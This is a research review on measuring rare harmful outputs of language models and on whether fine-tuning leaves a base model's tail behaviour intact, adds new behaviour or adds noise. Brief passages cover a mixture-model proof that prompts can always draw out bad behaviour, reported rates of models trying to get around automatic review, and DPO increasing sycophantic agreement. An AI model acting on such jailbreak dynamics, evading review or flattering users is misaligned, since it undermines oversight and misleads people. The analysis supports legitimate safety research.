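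OpenAI has published a different measurement for its reasoning models, called deployment simulation, in which it replays past conversations with a new model before release and counts how often the model misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test on four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at real usage. According to AlgeriaTech, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of about ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation gave more accurate estimates than deliberately difficult prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content.

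These rates are averages over real conversations, most of them harmless, so they aren't comparable with the figures for StrongREJECT. The method also can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of rare events in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. But the events were excessively long responses to artificial prompts, generated with greedy decoding, so the results are not evidence about harmful responses in the tail of the output distribution.

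Developers still mostly measure harmful behaviour in the largest models by counting failures directly. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review. They also cite a test in which a version of o4-mini showed no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.1%.

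## Whether unlikely outputs resemble the pretrained model's

Measuring how often a model produces harmful outputs isn't enough to tell where they come from. One view is that fine-tuning suppresses the pretrained model's behaviour without removing it, so rare failures resemble the base model's outputs. If so, a developer could learn what an aligned model's failures will look like by studying its base model. Rare outputs could instead be behaviour that fine-tuning created, or mostly incoherent text.

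### Three hypotheses about the tail

These hypotheses make different predictions about the log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_base(y)), which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an output y.

Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request with plain instructions 30% of the time, a joke 10% of the time, instructions in the style of an AI assistant 0.001% of the time, and word salad 0.0001% of the time. Otherwise it refuses or changes the subject. After fine-tuning, these four kinds of response have a total probability of 0.01%. If the tail is a scaled-down copy of the base model's behaviour, their proportions stay the same. In the last two columns of the table, half of the 0.01% goes to assistant-style instructions in one column and to word salad in the other, and the remaining half is split among all four kinds in the base model's proportions.

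| Response | Base | Log-ratio, scaled-down copy | Log-ratio, new behaviour | Log-ratio, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 30% | −8.3 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Joke | 10% | −8.3 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Assistant-style instructions | 0.001% | −8.3 | +1.6 | −9.0 |
| Word salad | 0.0001% | −8.3 | −9.0 | +3.9 |

If the fine-tuned model copies the pretrained model's distribution over unlikely outputs, the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the pretrained model's is the same for all of those outputs. If fine-tuning has added new behaviour, the log-ratio is high for particular coherent outputs. If it has added noise, the log-ratio is high for incoherent text. Noise is spread thinly over all kinds of strings, so its probability hardly depends on what the pretrained model would have written.

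The tail of a real model's output distribution may combine all three. For example, the RLHF target preserves relative probabilities from the reference model, not the base model, and only among responses with equal rewards.

The choice of outputs to score can bias the result. Samples from the aligned model overrepresent outputs that training made more likely. When both models' probabilities are rescaled to sum to one within any group of outputs, the average log-ratio of aligned to base probability over these samples is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. A fair test also needs samples from the base model. Output length can also affect the result, because per-token differences add up.

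### Why a harmful output doesn't settle the question

A harmful answer is compatible with all three hypotheses. Base models often comply with harmful requests, so a model that copied their behaviour would too. But an answer with tidy headings and a friendly closing question may combine pretrained knowledge with a style learned in fine-tuning. Preference training can also make compliance more common, as it did in the DPO experiment where refusals became rarer. Some "harmful" outputs are noise, like the incoherent responses in the repeated-sampling test by Nguyen and colleagues.

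To tell the hypotheses apart, a repeated-sampling study would need the base model's responses to the same requests. Angell and colleagues sampled only instruction-tuned models. Yang and colleagues use "base model" to mean whichever model they are testing, which may already have had post-training.

Jones and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they included base models when they calculated the probabilities of fixed harmful sentences. Those probabilities could be used to compute log-ratios between fine-tuned and base models for the chosen sentences, but the experiment used them to test forecasts. Sentences chosen in advance may also be unlike anything either model would write. Their smaller sampling experiment had no base model.

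### Evidence that the tail is inherited

Lake and colleagues prompted base models with a few example answers and rough hints about content. The responses were as similar to an aligned model's as aligned models' responses were to each other. This shows that the base model could already produce the aligned model's usual behaviour under a different prompt, but not that the aligned model's unusual behaviour also comes from the base model.

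Aligned models can still reproduce passages of pretraining text word for word. This is direct evidence about their outputs, but memorised passages may not be representative of other unlikely outputs.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a tendency it calls elasticity. In one experiment, three checkpoints were saved during supervised fine-tuning, and each was trained on text generated by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though by as little as 0.0002. The loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the model needed to change less.

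In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The scores of models that had seen more safe or positive examples fell faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. They interpret the slowdown as the model getting close to its pretrained distribution. But the second round trained the models directly on unsafe or negative text, and they measured its effect with a classifier's score, which can match the base model's average even when the text is quite different.

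*Language Models Resist Alignment* examines how a model's weights respond to more training, and all its experiments use supervised fine-tuning. A model could be easy to retrain towards its pretrained version even if its current unlikely outputs look nothing like the pretrained model's. A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), found that the training examples causing the most reversion towards the pretrained model are those that diverge most from the aligned model's predictions. Reversion therefore depends on the new data as well as on a general pull towards pretraining.

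### Evidence of new behaviour

When a model is asked to choose a number, there are few enough possible answers to measure the unlikely ones too. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The base models chose the lowest and highest numbers in the range less often than those in between (30% to 60% as often), while the tuned models almost never chose them. Only the tuned models avoided round numbers. The numbers the tuned models favoured varied from model to model, and the base model's choices did not predict them.

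Training suppressed some answers much more than others, which is evidence against the idea that the tuned model's unlikely outputs keep the pretrained model's probabilities, scaled down by a single factor. However, the evidence concerns instruction tuning as a whole, not preference fine-tuning alone, and avoiding round numbers is very different from producing a new kind of harmful response.

The repeated lighthouse stories suggest the same thing. The name "Elara" appeared 1.2 times per million words in the fiction that Hamilton and Mimno identified in OLMo 3's pretraining data, 108 times per million in the fiction used for post-training, and 1,221 times per million in the stories that the four models wrote. These stories are likely outputs, so they show that training can make a rare feature much more common, but they don't show what happens to unlikely outputs. The name's frequency in the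 pretraining data is also not the same as the probability that the base model would use it when given the same request.

The strongest theoretical claim comes from Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They study reasoning text that becomes strange or unreadable, and define drift as the forward KL divergence from human language to the model:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

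RLVR provably sets no upper limit on this quantity, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. This is because RLVR's reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning before it can change in any way that keeps the answer correct. Supervised fine-tuning ties the reasoning to a fixed dataset.

The theorem describes what the objective permits, counting any sequence of models with non-decreasing reward as a possible training run. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR doesn't by itself cause drift. Their drift measure can also become infinite if a model stops producing some kinds of human text, even if everything it writes is readable.

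The proof also assumes no KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the usual reverse-KL penalty limits how much less likely any response can become. The optimum's drift can therefore exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β, which is 10 log units over a whole response at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 log units, which is hardly a constraint.

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. Three other small models received part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the answer was harder to predict from reasoning learned through RLVR than from reasoning learned from supervised examples. Models from separate RLVR runs also had more difficulty predicting answers from each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run had changed the reasoning in a different way.

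Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning tasks that the base model can't do. But they compared RLVR with supervised training on the dataset's worked solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how readable the base models' reasoning was. Some of the apparent drift could be bad writing that the base models already produced.

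Their review of earlier work also describes an experiment in which removing unreadable passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. Text that looks like noise to a person can be useful to the model, so judging coherence alone isn't enough to separate noise from new behaviour. All of this concerns reasoning text under RLVR. Preference training usually scores the text that users read, so that text has less freedom to drift in this way.

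### A model as a mixture of behaviours

The copy hypothesis has a natural mathematical form. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's distribution as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$\pi = \alpha\, P_{-} + (1-\alpha)\, P_{+}$$

If training changes only the weight α, it multiplies the probability of every output that comes only from the bad part by the same factor, so the tail is an exact scaled-down copy of the pretrained model's.

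Wolf and colleagues use the mixture to prove that if α is above zero and the two parts are different enough, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. The argument is Bayesian. Text typical of P₋ makes the bad part a better explanation of the conversation so far, and so increases its weight. If each such sentence adds at least δ to the log-odds on average, the bad part reaches even odds after about

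$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\delta}$$

sentences. With δ = 2, that is 7 sentences for a weight of one in a million and 14 for one in a trillion. Making the bad part a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt.

The theorem holds even if fine-tuning changes P₋ from what it was in the base model. Any distribution can be split into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved part, even one whose bad behaviour was entirely absent from the base model. Successful jailbreaks are therefore no evidence that the bad part comes from pretraining.

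Measurements by Wolf and colleagues give some reason to doubt that fine-tuning leaves both parts intact. How distinguishable the parts are depends only on the badly behaved part P₋ and the well-behaved part P₊, not on the weight α. In preliminary results with LLaMA models, however, RLHF seemed to make undesired behaviour more distinguishable. If so, it changed at least one of the parts, though possibly only P₊. Another test is how a model continues after a harmful opening, which can change greatly when the training data include recoveries from such openings.

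A mixture with enough parts can match any distribution, so the idea is testable only if researchers fix the parts in advance. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) comes close to this for random choices by searching a bank of 100 opening texts for one that makes the base model answer as the model does after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model sharply towards this "seed" distribution. Preference training then concentrated probability on the seed distribution's peaks, which moved the model slightly away from the seed's original shape. An opening text found with one model family's base model also predicted the result of supervised fine-tuning in another family.

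These results suggest that supervised training selects an existing behaviour and preference training then reshapes it. But they rely on the best of 100 openings, selected after the fact, and no opening gave a good match for open-ended tasks such as inventing colour names. For those tasks, the seed had to be the supervised model's own distribution, so the result can't show whether the behaviour came from pretraining.

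### Supervised and preference training change different things

Researchers can use open checkpoints to see which training stage causes a change. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared models' one-word answers in 96 categories with the most common answers from 105 other models. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) then measured how the probabilities of particular choices changed. The table combines both papers' results for OLMo 3.1 32B and OLMo 3 7B.

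| Stage | Matches the most common answer (32B) | "Serendipity" when asked for any word (32B) | "Pesto" when asked to choose a sauce (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0 of 199 | 5% |
| Supervised | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| DPO | 58% | 7% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% | not given |

Supervised training contributed most to making the answers match those of other models. Much of this change came from selecting answers the base models already ranked highly. The base models put the common answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Part of the change also came from learning to answer rather than only continue text, as the base models did.

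DPO had the larger effect on recommendations. Most models recommend a different brand from the one they name first, such as Brooks rather than Nike. In three training pipelines, DPO raised the recommended brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points. It also tended to favour brands the base model had given lower probability, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.23. These correlations are weak, but sharpening would make them positive. For sauces, ketchup fell from 72% in the base model to 6% after DPO, and the odds of pesto against ketchup rose about 160-fold.

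Hardly any of this can have come from direct examples. In 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Parikh found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the recommended brand in response to a relevant request. The preferences were already partly present before fine-tuning. Tülu's base model continued a sentence recommending a web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but it continued a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. DPO seems to have strengthened an association that the base model already made when giving advice. However, while OLMo 3 7B's probabilities changed during DPO, its sampled recommendations changed during reinforcement learning.

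Other behaviours also change at different stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO as before it. In contrast, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in OLMo 3's choices between risky options after the supervised stage.

The effect of preference fine-tuning seems to depend on the contrast between preferred and weaker responses, as well as on the preferred responses themselves. In *Olmo 3* (2025), further supervised training on the preferred responses alone made the model worse on every evaluation, while DPO on the same responses paired with weaker ones improved it. DPO may therefore change a model's unlikely outputs in ways that no one would expect from the preferred responses alone.

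### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would follow rare outputs through the training stages of an open model such as OLMo 3. Researchers would choose a kind of rare output, collect examples from each checkpoint at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and compute the probability of every example under every checkpoint. They would also score each example with a reward model and have people judge its coherence. For each prompt and later stage s, they could then fit

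$$\log \pi_s(y) = a + b\,\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + c\,r(y) + \text{residual}$$

The coefficient b measures how closely the later model follows the base model, and c measures how much reward changes the result. The hypotheses predict the following.

| Account | b | c | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down copy | 1 | 0 | Small |
| Sharpening | Above 1 | 0 | Small |
| Exact RLHF target, with the reference in place of the base | 1 | 1/β | Small |
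| New behaviour | No fixed value | No fixed value | Large and positive for some coherent outputs |
| Noise | About 0 | About 0 | No pattern by content |

Repeating the fit with the supervised model in place of the base model would separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference fine-tuning. If the probabilities of rare outputs closely matched the supervised model's but not the base model's, they would come from supervised fine-tuning. Grouping the examples by base probability and reward would reveal any patterns that a straight line misses.

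Collecting the examples takes most of the computation, because at a rate of one in 10,000, finding 200 requires about two million ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation, in which an altered, less safe model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. Researchers would still need to weight the examples to correct for the altered opening. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for finding probable responses that show a given rare behaviour. In its tests, no earlier training method did better than fine-tuning the model on genuine examples collected by ordinary sampling, which helps little when even the first examples are hard to find.

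The prompt format also complicates the comparison, because a base model may never have seen the markers that separate a user's turn from an assistant's. It could give an answer a low probability because the format is unfamiliar rather than because of the content. Scoring the same answers under the base model in several formats, including one with a few example answers, would show how much the format affects their probabilities.

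Several studies have carried out parts of this experiment:

- Parikh scored the same short answers at every stage and related the changes to base probability, but not to a reward.
- *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) scores a fixed set of texts under OLMo 2 checkpoints from pretraining to RLVR, with identical tokens and positions each time.
- *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* groups correct solutions by their likelihood under the base model, and reports that RLVR tends to make the unlikely ones rarer still.
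- *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) scores an RLVR model's solutions under its base model, and finds them among those the base model tends to write.
- *The Invisible Leash* (2025) samples repeatedly from models before and after RLVR. The trained models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could, but they lost more than they gained.

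The last three concern reasoning problems, where a correct answer earns a reward however rare it is. Their results may not apply to rare harmful answers, which training is meant to remove. An easier first step would be to extend Parikh's method to the least likely answers in a category with a few hundred possible one-word answers.
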